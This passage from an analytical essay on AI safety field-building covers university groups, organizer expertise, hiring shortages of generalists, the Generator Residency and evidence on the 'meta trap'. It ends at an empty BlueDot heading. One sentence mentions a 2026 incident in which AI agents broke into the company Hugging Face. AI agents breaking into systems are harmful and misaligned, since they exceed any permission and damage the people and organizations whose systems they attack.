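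A year later, in July 2026, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative (2026) described a sharper division of labour. It wanted organizers with a lot of context to spend their time on the most promising members, and those with less to handle finance spreadsheets and application logistics while they learned more about the field. The group used a two-week work trial to assess how quickly new organizers finished tasks, how conscientious they were, how well they worked with the team, and whether they cared enough to put in the hours.

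None of these qualities is knowledge of AI safety. The group chose generalists, meaning people who are good at getting things done, and kept them out of jobs that required expertise until they had some. Bergal had made almost the same exception for operational organizers in 2022. This arrangement seems sensible for a large group, but three students who have just founded a club can't divide the work this way.

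### Graduate students and professional researchers

Groups can also get better-informed organizers by recruiting people who are further along in their studies. An organizer who collected advice at a workshop in Berkeley in January 2025 told groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something important within two or three years. The organizer reasoned that AI might soon be able to do most remote work, including safety research, so groups did not have time to train first-year students. The organizer also advised those not already doing valuable research to work out whether they could be in two or three years and, if so, to use the group to help them get there, for instance by organizing study groups on subjects they needed to learn.

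One reader thought this overstated the advantage of graduate students. The reader argued that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of its best work, and that over two years an undergraduate might well be the better choice. The writer found this encouraging, since undergraduates are also easier to involve. Organizers surveyed in 2024 were also very confident that graduate students were hard to attract, and some thought the best approach was to offer them a leadership or mentoring role.

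Georgia Tech's organizers made a similar plan in 2025. They reckoned that a good first-year undergraduate needed at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only needed to change the direction of their research. They intended to advertise less to undergraduates and do more for graduate students. The admissions figures for their technical introductory course the following year are mixed:

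| | Applied, autumn 2025 | Accepted, autumn 2025 | Applied, spring 2026 | Accepted, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 67 | 18 | 50 | 38 |
| Graduate students | 54 | 27 | 35 | 28 |
| Non-students | 29 | 13 | 3 | 2 |

In the autumn, the group accepted half of the graduate students who applied to its course but only 27% of the undergraduates. In the spring, with fewer applications, it accepted 80% of graduate students and 76% of undergraduates, and undergraduates were again the majority. Most of the group's organizers had come from the course, so these figures give some idea of who might organize next. Undergraduates were still among the group's leaders, and in April 2026 Georgia Tech named a second-year student as one of the co-directors.

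The University of British Columbia's group, for example, combined less experienced organizers with a more experienced teacher. Lucy and Josh launched it in their final year as undergraduates. They found Justice, a doctoral student in computer science who worked on simulating rare events in safety-critical systems, to teach their advanced technical course. He thought his background had helped a lot in answering questions and giving advice, but that someone who had completed the exercises and knew the programming library well could facilitate without being an active machine learning researcher.

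Justice had applied unsuccessfully for a grant to do AI safety research. If he hadn't run the course, he would have worked as a teaching assistant, which took more time and taught him less of what he needed. So the group may have had a better facilitator than it otherwise could have because research funding was scarce. He didn't think this was ideal, and generally recommended that safety researchers do research instead, unless they could teach on a Saturday and be just as productive the rest of the week.

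#### A researcher who became a co-director

The clearest case of someone with research experience moving into group leadership is Harrison Gietz, who became co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in England around September 2024. The Hub runs courses and research programmes for students and professionals. According to a profile by Longview, the grantmaking organization where he now works, Gietz had published research on making machine learning systems robust and on experimental physics. He had also taken part in research programmes at MATS and the Center for AI Safety.

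Harrison nearly turned down his field-building job at Cambridge, and planned to return to research after a year, perhaps by starting a doctorate. But he found that he enjoyed running projects and managing people more than doing research. *What I Love About AI Safety Fieldbuilding at Cambridge*, written about six months into the job, describes it as a mix of operations, strategy, managing people and sometimes reading technical work. He thought a field-builder often shaped the field more than an individual researcher did, for example by choosing which researchers would mentor participants.

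In October 2025, he judged the move at least ten times as good as what he would otherwise have done. By then he was managing programmes at a larger research organization, and he argued that understanding how research works is valuable in such jobs and rare among applicants. He had done both kinds of work and could compare them, so the choice was a considered one, or at least became one. His tenfold estimate is less reliable, since he can't observe the research he would have done and people whose careers go well tend to approve of their decisions. It also isn't clear how much the hub's earlier leaders knew, so we can't say whether he replaced people without expertise.

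Even the Cambridge AI Safety Hub did not require a research record when it advertised for a programme manager in July 2025. It wanted someone who understood the main problems, current methods and continuing debates in AI safety research, and could explain them to people who weren't researchers. It also required experience of running events or courses. It listed a background in computer science or mathematics, and two years of work in AI safety, research coordination or technical education, as helpful but not required. The job paid £50,000 to £56,000 a year and called for more knowledge of the field than Kairos asked of an unpaid student.

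### Training organizers after they start

Funders could also accept people who knew little about AI safety and teach them, but Kairos's training is mostly about how to run a group. In the programme that preceded Pathfinder, Kairos paired each new organizer with an experienced one for at least three weeks, and each pair wrote a plan for the semester. Kairos supported organizers at more than 35 universities this way.

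Mentoring in Pathfinder is similar. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, mentors hold three weekly hour-long calls with their organizer, then meet every month or two. Kairos looks for mentors who are reliable, communicate well and want to mentor, and who have typically organized a university group for at least a year. It does not require research experience.

A mentor like this can help a student avoid booking a retreat in exam week, and may well know a lot about AI safety. But a student who spends three hours discussing plans and budgets with a mentor won't necessarily learn to explain why a test for dangerous behaviour might fail. Kairos also gives organizers access to workshops, an online community and dozens of articles on building a group, so they can learn more if they choose to.

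Open Philanthropy supported learning the subject more directly. By 2025 its organizers could spend up to 10% of their paid time on it, for example by reading papers on how large language models work internally or writing blog posts about what they were learning. Introductory material did not count. For a student paid for ten hours a week, the limit was one hour. This is half of Cotton-Barratt's suggested minimum, but the pages describing Pathfinder don't mention any paid time for learning.

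Some groups train their own new organizers. At Georgia Tech, each new organizer meets an experienced one for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. The group began recommending this partly because core organizers in many AI safety groups knew little about each other's interests and plans. These meetings probably pass on context quite well, since a new organizer can ask who works on what and which programmes are worth applying for, but they are too short for the reading and debate needed to become fluent in AI safety.

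In its announcement of a $50 million grant, Kairos (2026) said it wanted to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups, and residencies where organizers can learn from other groups and support them. A well-informed regional organizer might suit small clubs at universities that have no AI safety researchers.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which works with Kairos to find students to start new groups, is considering lending founders experienced organizers to take on some of the work. The initiative recognizes that people are put off partly because founders need enough confidence in their own knowledge to lead, usually alone. Help from an experienced organizer would reduce this problem, but might also lead students to start groups before they know enough to run them alone.

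### Learning by running the group

At the University of British Columbia, nobody was available to lead an introductory course on AI policy, so the group ran a weekly policy reading group instead. Its facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning sessions. They covered California's vetoed AI safety bill, the European Union's AI law, competition policy and Chinese regulation. Only about five people came on average, and the founders recommended that groups run a programme with more commitment if they could manage one. But by preparing the sessions, the facilitators studied policy each week as part of their organizing.

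The group's main technical course was less demanding for its organizers. Participants read in silence for about an hour and then discussed the reading for another hour, with dinner provided. The group accepted 32 of 58 applicants in its first term, but only one participant wanted to facilitate in the second, which limited the group's choice of new organizers. The course does not seem to have changed many participants' career plans, since their median agreement that they intended to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI was the same in the last session as in the first.

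Georgia Tech's organizers had a chance to learn policy by doing it when their group responded to two federal requests for comment on national AI plans. Around 12 members helped write the responses over about three weeks. It was the first time the group had directly involved public policy students and staff, and the effort grew into a permanent working group. Detailed criticism of the responses would make this work practice in the sense used here, but it is not clear whether officials or other analysts gave any.

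Georgia Tech also tried to move toward the Berkeley model. It had long struggled to find research mentors because no professor there was actively interested in AI safety. In spring 2025 it began using professors as mentors and experienced organizers as research managers. More than 30 students answered its call in April, and six projects were running that summer. An organizer at the University of Chicago replied that the same arrangement had worked well there. It usually still required an outside mentor, but took little of the mentor's time.

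The later results were disappointing. In July 2026 the group reported on six projects for which it had proposed the ideas, formed the teams and done the mentoring itself. It thought only two were likely to produce something publishable, and both had taken far longer than planned. The main reason participants gave was lack of time, and the organizers managing the projects were short of time too. It had also been too easy to agree to a project and slack off later. These students had made a much weaker commitment than members of the Berkeley club, who had competed for their places and put in 15 hours a week.

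Its technical study groups did worse. They followed the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme for safety research engineers, and organizers helped when asked. About 40 people took part, but only two still worked with the group by July 2026. The organizers concluded that people can't get through such a demanding curriculum with so little contact, and replaced the study groups with workshops of two or three hours on single subjects. The British Columbia group lost far fewer people from its version, which met for four hours every Thursday evening with Justice there to help and dinner provided, although participants got through only half of the first chapter in seven weeks.

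By 2026 Georgia Tech was also planning to spend less of its introductory course on technical problems and papers, and more on strategy and the reasons for taking AI safety seriously. Several of its talks about technical papers had been too narrow and too hard for the audience. The new course may well be better for newcomers, but organizers will get less technical practice from teaching strategy each semester than they would from explaining papers.

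### Why the groups changed

The criticism of 2022 may have contributed to these changes. But Bergal set out her criteria in August of that year, when Hawking and Williamson were publishing their complaints, so the main funder already held a similar view. Georgia Tech's organizers gave other reasons for later changes. They chose knowledgeable facilitators because participants found them useful, and turned toward graduate students partly because they expected some of the dangers from AI to arrive soon. That expectation is a better-documented cause of the interest in graduate students than the criticism of organizers.

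The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had given heavily to effective altruist causes, explains less of the change. It came in November 2022, three months after Open Philanthropy said it wanted to fund groups focused directly on AI safety. Open Philanthropy kept funding groups afterwards, and its *University Organizer Fellowship* puts grants under the programme from 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million. The scandal may have made some groups more eager to distance themselves from effective altruism, since organizers in 2024 mentioned the movement's reputation as one reason to do so. But they disagreed about whether this was a good idea, and changing a group's name does not require its organizers to learn more about AI.

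When Open Philanthropy handed the programme over to Kairos in 2025, it explained that it generally liked to pass on small grant programmes, and that Kairos had a strong team and a good record of supporting groups. The change of funder therefore does not look like a reaction to uninformed organizers either.

ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, after the first AI safety groups had separated from effective altruism clubs, so it can't have caused that split. But growing interest in AI probably helped the new groups expand. Estimates of their number rose from about 30 in late 2022 to about 70 in 2024. Lucy and Josh thought the growing popularity of language models was one reason for the strong interest in their group. More recently, Kairos said that applicants often mentioned the AI model Claude Mythos or the 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face.

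Groups with more applicants can be more selective. Georgia Tech accepted 39% of applicants to its technical course when it had 150, and 77% when it had 88. A bigger pool makes it easier to find a doctoral student to teach, but the group also needs more facilitators to run the extra sections. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech turned away several strong applicants because it lacked capacity.

The growth of research probably mattered too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted the equivalent of 620 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with the 484 that a model from 2022 had predicted for that year. More researchers can mean more mentors, summer programmes and chances for an organizer to gain practice before she graduates. But the growth could also weaken groups, because a student who gets a research position may stop organizing. The Chicago organizer said that three students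 there had left university, and he thought this tended to happen with the people most serious about having an impact soon.

Growth could have lowered the average organizer's knowledge even while the best groups improved. Pathfinder went from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, many of whom must be fairly new to the role. The Seeding Initiative found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities and is looking for founders at many of the others. Kairos could track this average by asking each applicant about courses, research and policy work, and publishing the totals every year.

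## The shortage of generalists reported in 2026

In April 2026, staff who run AI safety training programmes at Kairos and at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety organizations in Berkeley, argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that people who would be good at running projects now go into research because they can see how to get there. This is nearly the opposite of the problem critics suspected in 2022, when they thought students were running clubs partly because research jobs were scarce.

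*A generalist thinks in terms of problems*, a post from August 2026, explains that Kairos uses "generalists" to mean people who work as programme managers, field-builders, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and founders.

A student who wants to do research can take an online course from BlueDot Impact, learn engineering with ARENA, do a supervised project through SPAR and then apply to MATS. Each programme gives her something to put on her next application, but if she wants to manage projects instead, she can run a university group well and hope that a field-building organization hires her. Kairos and Constellation think getting into this work was easier several years ago, when the field had fewer institutions and people could test themselves by starting something. They say some entry points have since disappeared, and fewer people are aiming for these jobs because of anxiety about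 how soon powerful AI will arrive.

Students may also prefer research for other reasons. 80,000 Hours says the median technical job pays more than the median field-building job, and people outside AI safety understand research more easily. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, says most university organizers still aim for research because they usually study computer science and because technical jobs tend to pay better. A clearer career path for programme managers would not change this difference in pay.

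Nobody appears to have counted how many people took generalist jobs in 2022, so the reported reversal is based on impressions. It is plausible, because more than 20 research fellowships have started in the past few years.

### Fellows, openings and applicants

Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and about seven other programmes to train around 300. They based the first figure on public and private information about 20 fellowships, and on extrapolation from data up to late 2024. They based the second mostly on public data.

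Both figures count places, so someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer is counted twice. This probably inflates the research figure more, because research programmes are designed to follow one another.

The figure of 300 also overstates how many generalists the field is training, because it includes journalists, founders, communicators, and people preparing for policy jobs in Washington and Brussels. It includes the students in Pathfinder too, most of whom still intend to do research.

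There are seven or eight research fellows for every other fellow, but jobs in the field are also mostly in research. According to the same post, a few thousand people do research in AI safety and a few hundred do other work, a ratio of roughly ten to one. Those headcounts may be too high, since 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at "over a thousand" full-time people in 2025. We can't tell from the number of fellows whether there is a shortage unless we also know how many jobs are open.

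Between 12 August and 17 September 2025, one job seeker found 25 generalist positions in AI safety on four job boards. That rate would mean about 250 a year, which is a lot for a part of the field that employs a few hundred people. The estimate is rough, because five weeks is a short period and he counted only jobs that suited someone with experience in operations and finance.

By comparison, Kairos and Constellation estimated that organizations hire 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year from Pathfinder and the few field-building places in Constellation's Astra fellowship. The estimate leaves out people hired through a friend or an ordinary application, so it doesn't cover the whole field.

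They reported that many organizations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research job, but only 0 to 5 people who meet the core requirements for other jobs, even when hundreds apply. Those requirements are strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. They based this on their own hiring and on anecdotes from other organizations, which they did not name because they had not asked permission.

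An employer can end up with so few candidates even when many capable managers apply. Suppose that 300 people apply for a job, that a fifth of them are competent enough, that a third of those are committed to the mission, and that a fifth of those know the field:

| Requirements | Applicants who meet them |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Competence | 60 |
| Competence and commitment | 20 |
| Competence, commitment and context | 4 |

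In this invented case, the employer turns away 16 competent and committed people because they don't know enough about AI safety. Another employer might have only four suitable candidates because few applicants could manage a project. Kairos and Constellation didn't say which problem was more common, though an employer could find out by recording which requirement each rejected applicant failed. The jobs they described needed more context than a BlueDot course provides, so their sample was limited to employers who already thought context was necessary.

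The authors had a stake in the conclusion. The post announced the Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists that Kairos and Constellation run together, and both organizations employ generalists. However, Kairos also runs SPAR, a research training programme, so it would not obviously gain from persuading people that such training matters less. The authors drew on two years of running programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior people in the previous six months, and said they were fairly confident.

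They said that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but did not claim that a generalist is worth more. In their view, the field has more good ideas and money than people who can put them to use. They also thought that an extra researcher from outside the top 10% adds less than before.

80,000 Hours went further and called field-building "badly neglected". Leaders across the field had broadly agreed that it was among the most valuable kinds of work and that many people in direct roles should move into it. Most of these leaders presumably need staff, and 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organization. It also cites the fellowship count by Kairos and Constellation, so its agreement on that point is not independent evidence.

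It does add one useful case. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. This comparison also needs care, because it counts everyone who applied for the fellowship but only the qualified applicants for the job. Even so, IAPS evidently had trouble hiring, although it was well known enough to attract thousands of fellowship applicants.

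### Hard ops and soft ops

Kairos and Constellation think experienced managers from outside AI safety can do what they call "hard ops", which includes finance, law and personnel. An accountant, for example, doesn't need an opinion about AI to pay a fellow's stipend correctly. But they think people in "soft ops", which includes managing programmes and developing talent, need to understand the field well enough to notice opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

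Admissions are a good example. Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes research programmes that accept people who don't care much about existential risk and may later choose a job at an AI company over one at a safety research organization. A manager from another field might admit the applicants with the best grades and consider the programme a success.

#### Learning the field in weeks

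A commenter who does soft ops for a think tank thought Kairos and Constellation were giving too much weight to familiarity with AI safety. The think tank works on dozens of issues. The commenter said that a really good manager can learn enough about a new one in two or three weeks, but that skill at managing people and projects is much harder to teach.

One of the authors replied, speaking only for himself, that it depends on how much the person has to decide. In a small organization, a programme manager makes strategic judgment calls nearly every week, and people who don't understand AI safety well tend to get them wrong. He thought newcomers usually start with a poor idea of the field's priorities and can take months to learn enough for core work, and that many never do. A small organization may not be able to take that risk. He agreed that some outsiders do well, especially at larger organizations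 where jobs are more specialized.

Both may be right about their own workplaces. A think tank that covers dozens of issues probably has an expert on each, who can correct a new manager's mistake before it does much harm. In a team of four, the manager may be the only person reviewing a decision. If so, employers should require less context as they grow.

The review of talent constraints is a small piece of evidence about how long this learning takes. Its author had been involved in AI safety for only four months, but wrote a detailed account of hiring across the field and asked many more experienced people to check it. Most newcomers would probably take longer, because the author had a background in effective altruism groups, a full-time place in Astra's field-building track and a good mentor. The author thought it would be very hard to become a field-builder without a similar opportunity.

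#### Asking a specialist

Another commenter gave the example of a manager developing a training course. She hires an expert to write the material and looks after the schedule, staff, budget and quality. She doesn't need to know the subject, and an expert in it might be bad at her job.

This works best when the programme manager can separate out the technical decisions and hand them over. But someone still has to decide whether the course is worth offering, and a manager who has to ask the founder every week saves the founder less work than it seems.

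The same commenter suggested that small organizations share specialists part-time. That would suit finance and law, where an organization may need only a day's work a week. It would be harder with programme management, since much of the job is keeping up with recent developments in the programme.

#### Screening out experienced people

A third commenter had spent more than 12 years setting up organizations, including their legal structure, compliance, governance and internal systems. Employers had repeatedly rejected this person's CV for lack of a background in AI safety. The commenter proposed that employers test competence first and teach context afterwards.

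Most of this work is hard ops, for which Kairos and Constellation think outsiders are usually good enough. So if the account is accurate, some employers require context for more roles than even its main advocates recommend. The employers may have had other reasons for saying no, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to hear all of them.

Outsiders are sometimes hired. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for a panel discussion, introduces Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, a safety organization in London. She previously worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service. Her job is largely on the hard side, so her example is consistent with the distinction.

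Some employers look for both qualities among people they already know. In the discussion of *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, someone who runs educational programmes said that they too had struggled to hire from outside the field because context mattered so much. They had found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done, and now held volunteer days partly for this purpose. They also trained their own facilitators before a course on evaluating AI systems. Hiring from among volunteers is sensible for a small employer, but it favours people who live nearby and can afford to work unpaid.

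### What organizations and applicants reported

Two people who were trying to move into AI safety ran a small interview study at about the same time. They wrote nearly all of it before learning of the post by Kairos and Constellation, so it is fairly independent of that post. They approached around 20 organizations, and 12 replied. Their first report draws on eight interviews with seven people, counting a second conversation with one person and one written answer. Most of the seven worked in field-building or governance, and the two interviewers admitted that their own job searches had made them likely to see a gap.

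The study supports part of the April claim. Nearly all the interviewees hired mainly through personal connections. Several had advertised publicly but got few applicants, or got applicants who didn't know the field. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the roles they filled in a year were related to operations in AI safety. But one small, established research organization said operations hiring was not among its main problems, since it had recently filled a post through a referral.

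An organization that hires well through referrals may not notice a shortage elsewhere. Hiring this way also doesn't help a capable applicant who doesn't know anyone there.

The interviewees disagreed with Kairos and Constellation about who was missing. Several thought there were plenty of keen juniors already in the community, but too few people with years of experience in operations, management or dealing with institutions. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organization had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and that person learned enough within weeks and was very successful.

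A reader who used to run a small AI safety organization in Australia and New Zealand suspected that people who say "weeks" have low standards, unless they provide an unusual amount of individual mentoring. He thought an employer must either insist on an understanding of strategy from the start or hire someone without much of it and severely limit her chances of promotion, which might be fine for an accountant. He also worried that once an outsider had joined the field, another organization might hire her for a job that didn't suit her.

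The interviewees disagreed about whether research managers need a research background. One thought that a strong project manager without one would struggle, while another thought that seniority mattered more and that such a manager could learn the context in weeks. They also disagreed about whether to judge applicants mainly on commitment or on professional skill. According to the study, employers can confuse a lack of context with a lack of commitment. Someone who has spent half a year trying to enter the field may still seem uninterested because she doesn't use its vocabulary.

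*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reached similar conclusions. It found that senior operations staff are especially scarce, and that employers usually have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who are less committed. Its evidence overlaps with that of the other sources, though. The review relies heavily on posts by a few people and organizations, and its author thanks both of the interview study's authors for comments.

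Readers disputed its claim that there are "close to no pools" of people with field-building experience outside AI safety. One pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone has around four million members and is about 130 years old. Labour, religious and health movements have also employed organizers for decades. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to search for, because they don't gather in one place and their job titles rarely mention field-building.

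That answer gives employers a reason to search for "organizer" or "campaign director" instead. An experienced union organizer would still have to learn what AI safety researchers do, but she already knows how to recruit volunteers, train new leaders and keep a local branch from collapsing when its founder leaves. AI safety groups commonly have trouble with these tasks.

#### One generalist's job search

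A freelance web designer who became worried about AI in late 2025 published an account of trying to enter the field. The designer took a course on effective altruism, had two career advice calls, and volunteered for two AI safety organizations. The designer interviewed users and redesigned an events page for one, and rebranded the other, rebuilt its whole website, and set up a database. People kept confirming that these skills were needed, though job boards rarely listed them. By June 2026, after six months of treating paid work like a side project, the designer had some promising leads but no contract.

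Advisers also repeatedly recommended writing in public to demonstrate clear thinking and concern about AI. The designer doubted this was a good use of time for someone whose job would not involve writing. The designer had also heard worries that organizations were taking advantage of people who needed to work for free before anyone would pay them.

We can't tell from one person's job search how many employers went without a web designer. But the organizations had evidently trusted a newcomer to rebuild their websites, so lack of context didn't prevent useful work. Calling a web designer a generalist is also odd. People in AI safety sometimes use the word for anyone who doesn't do research or policy, which makes it harder to say what is in short supply.

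Experienced people have described similar difficulties. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the follow-up to the interview study, draws on 25 further interviews. In it, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. All 13 had tried to make the move, so the report can't show how many similar people considered the field but didn't try to enter it.

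### Who is missing

Many people seem to want these jobs. A commenter on Roman's overview said there were 300 to 500 applicants per position, in line with what Kairos and Constellation reported. A person who runs a career bootcamp for the Centre for Effective Altruism was surprised to read that senior people were scarce, because relatively many accomplished professionals attended the bootcamp, often generalists who wanted to work on AI safety.

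Roman thinks that mid-career applicants lack context and young ones lack skills. If so, employers can't find people who have both, and whom they should hire depends on which they can teach more quickly. Kairos and Constellation think motivated juniors can learn the job fairly fast, while most of the interviewees would rather teach AI safety to someone who already knows how to manage. Neither has published a comparison of how the two kinds of recruit turned out.

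Senior people are also scarce in research. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others was making employers extremely selective. A young field has few people with ten years' experience in it, whatever their job. The reported shortage of senior generalists is therefore partly a result of the field's age, and more fellowships for beginners won't solve it soon.

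The requirement for context helps cause the shortage because employers count only applicants who meet it. Generalists also have trouble getting that context. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that people usually gain context and prove their commitment through fellowships, but most fellowships select for research skills. Someone good at managing projects can't easily get into the programmes that would make employers take her seriously, so she has to rely on friends in the field or months of unpaid work.

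Dropping the requirement for subject expertise would be a mistake in jobs that involve choosing who gets a place or a grant. The best way to ease the shortage there is probably to give capable managers somewhere to learn the subject. Employers could drop the requirement for finance, personnel and most web design, and relax it for jobs where an informed colleague checks the important decisions. The 80,000 Hours standard for field-builders, understanding the basics and following recent developments, seems achievable within a few months for someone who already has the other skills.

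According to the review, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. One grantmaker said that funders often prefer to hire a committed young person and wait for them to learn, because experienced outsiders have not always done well in the job. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and it also advertises for senior generalists. With that much money involved, the funder has good reason to want both experience and context, but it may have to accept less of one.

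### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the residency to give generalists the kind of training and reputation that researchers get from fellowships. It ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, free housing and a project budget. They spent the first few weeks meeting people and refining proposals, then carried out their projects with advice from experienced staff at several safety organizations.

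About 1,500 people applied, according to a correction in the discussion of the April post, and 27 took part. That is less than 2%, which made the programme about as hard to enter as the most selective research fellowships. The other applicants still needed another way into the field.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes several residents' efforts to address the shortage. Two residents organized Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, who had typically received no training when they took the role. He also began testing a series of management workshops. Bryan Sukidi built a directory through which programmes and employers can share information about promising applicants, with the applicants' consent. The directory might help people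 who lack personal connections, but only if a programme has already noticed them.

Others learned by assisting someone more senior. Eliana Du worked as chief of staff to the head of Constellation's events and visitors team, where she handled emails, helped with the search for a chief executive and prepared materials for people starting jobs at AI companies. She said the work gave her a fuller understanding of the field. Teaching context this way takes little extra effort, because the resident does useful work while she learns and an experienced person can catch her mistakes.

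*A generalist thinks in terms of problems* calls almost all the residency's outcomes "really awesome", but neither Kairos nor Constellation appears to have published placement figures. They hoped that most residents who wanted jobs would have one at an effective organization within a year, by August 2027. If all 27 residents wanted jobs, 14 placements would meet that goal. That is more than the 5 to 10 field-builders a year that organizations had been hiring from Pathfinder and Astra, but it would fill only a small share of 250 openings.

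In its funding announcement, Kairos (2026) said that it had three staff in January, had doubled in size within six months, and was hiring for ten more roles. So it found some of the people it had called scarce, perhaps because it meets many candidates through its own programmes. It also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of those programmes, but did not say how many had become researchers.

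A group of early-career generalists in London has since started Gen Stream for people at an earlier stage. They describe the Generator Residency as excellent, but note that it is in the United States, runs once a year and suits people already some way into the field. Gen Stream's organisers look for competence, good judgment and thoughtfulness about AI risk more than credentials, so their programme is a fairly direct test of whether people can learn the context after being selected. They warn applicants that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

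## Whether groups became less absorbed in their own growth

A group in the meta trap mostly produces people who enlarge it or start other groups like it. Nobody has published a comparison of similar AI safety groups in 2022 and now, using the same measure, that would show whether they have moved away from this. There is some evidence that organizers now tend to move on to research, but almost none about how they spend their time or what newcomers think of them. Programmes still report their own growth as a success.

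### Four symptoms

| Symptom | Around 2022 | Latest figure | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active members become organizers instead of object-level workers | Williamson's guess: 70% of the most promising members | Lucy and Josh: 12 leaders and about 50 participants in one group | No |
| Organizers spend most of their time on growth | Williamson's estimate: over 70 to 80% of it, for most organizers | None | No |
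| People count members instead of work done | Mukobi: students steered into valuable careers | Kairos: over 100 organizers a semester, and about 80 people in full-time jobs | Partly |
| Newcomers think the group exists to recruit | Anecdotes, such as remarks overheard at one freshers' fair | None | No |

The British Columbia group had about one leader for every four participants. That is well below Williamson's 70%, but she was guessing about the keenest members of effective altruism groups, while Lucy and Josh counted everyone in the first year of an AI safety group. A new group also needs many organizers for its size. To measure this symptom properly, someone would have to list a group's active members in one term and find out what they were doing two years later. A student who ran the club for a year and then became a researcher should count as a researcher.

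No recent survey shows how organizers spend their time, but Lucy and Josh's experience suggests why they might now spend less of it on publicity. They found that department newsletters were by far the best way to reach students and took little effort. Stalls at two club fairs attracted around 100 interested people, but took a long time and often missed the most promising students. An organizer who recruits by newsletter has more time to study, even if she cares about growth as much as ever.

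Organizers and funders still count both the people they reach and the people who go on to work on AI safety. Before their first year, Lucy and Josh hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because of the group. But the successes they list include more than 150 people on the group's Slack and the top Google result for "UBC AI safety". In an earlier job advertisement, Kairos said it had trained over 600 people in its first year and helped university groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100. It has since reported jobs as well. Mukobi was already counting careers in 2022, so these examples don't show a trend.

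Someone whose job is to start groups can reasonably measure progress by counting them. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative lists 36 priority American universities and colleges that have no AI safety group, and a first group at any of them might introduce many students to the subject. If the new groups mainly produced founders for more groups, that would be a symptom of the meta trap.

Nobody seems to have asked newcomers for their impressions. An organizer could hand out a card after the first meeting with the question "What do you think this group is for?"

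### Where members and fellows went

Programmes publish more about their alumni's careers than about any of these symptoms, but they rarely compare those careers with other people's. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, checked the public claims of 17 programmes, including Pathfinder and BlueDot. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

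She argues that a job adds to the field only if the person would not have got it without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Programmes sometimes ask alumni about the first condition, but none of the 17 had published anything on the second. She thinks a placement rate means less for junior researchers if the field is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests.

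#### Pathfinder

80,000 Hours says that most participants in Pathfinder, the fellowship for university organizers, have gone on to pursue research roles. This is the best evidence that organizers are not caught in the meta trap, since people who were would have stayed in recruitment.

This evidence is weak, however. 80,000 Hours gives no number or date for the follow-up, and a person can pursue a research role without getting one. There is no comparable figure for the organizers of 2022, some of whom also became researchers. Many Pathfinder students probably wanted to do research before they ran a group, so we can't credit the fellowship with the result. The evidence also covers only the organizers, and an organizer could leave for a research job after persuading her best members to spend their time recruiting.

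#### The British Columbia group

Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and guess that the group influenced at least some of them. Lucy met one promising student at a dance class, where she happened to mention how soon powerful AI might arrive. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and was later accepted by both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, though he might have done just as well without the group.

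The founders also asked participants in their technical course to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered in the first session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered in the last. The answers were anonymous, so the founders could not compare each person's first and last answers.

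The six missing answers could account for the whole rise. The averages imply that the 22 answers at the start added up to 75 points and the 16 at the end to 59. If those 16 people had also answered at the start and none had changed their answers, the other six would have given 16 points between them, an average of 2.7. It would not be surprising if the people who stopped coming were slightly below the midpoint of the scale. A few keen students may instead have missed the last session, which would have hidden a real change.

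Josh had expected more students to change their career plans. He believed students often gave their careers little thought, so strong arguments about AI risk might be enough to persuade many of them. Afterwards he suspected that the jobs seemed out of reach, that some students had financial or family constraints, and that people usually need months or years to absorb the arguments. Most of these explanations are unrelated to how much the organizers knew.

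The founders also had little success getting course participants to work on the problem during the year. They offered an optional project over the reading break, which nobody did, and then a small hackathon just before final exams, which two people attended.

#### BlueDot

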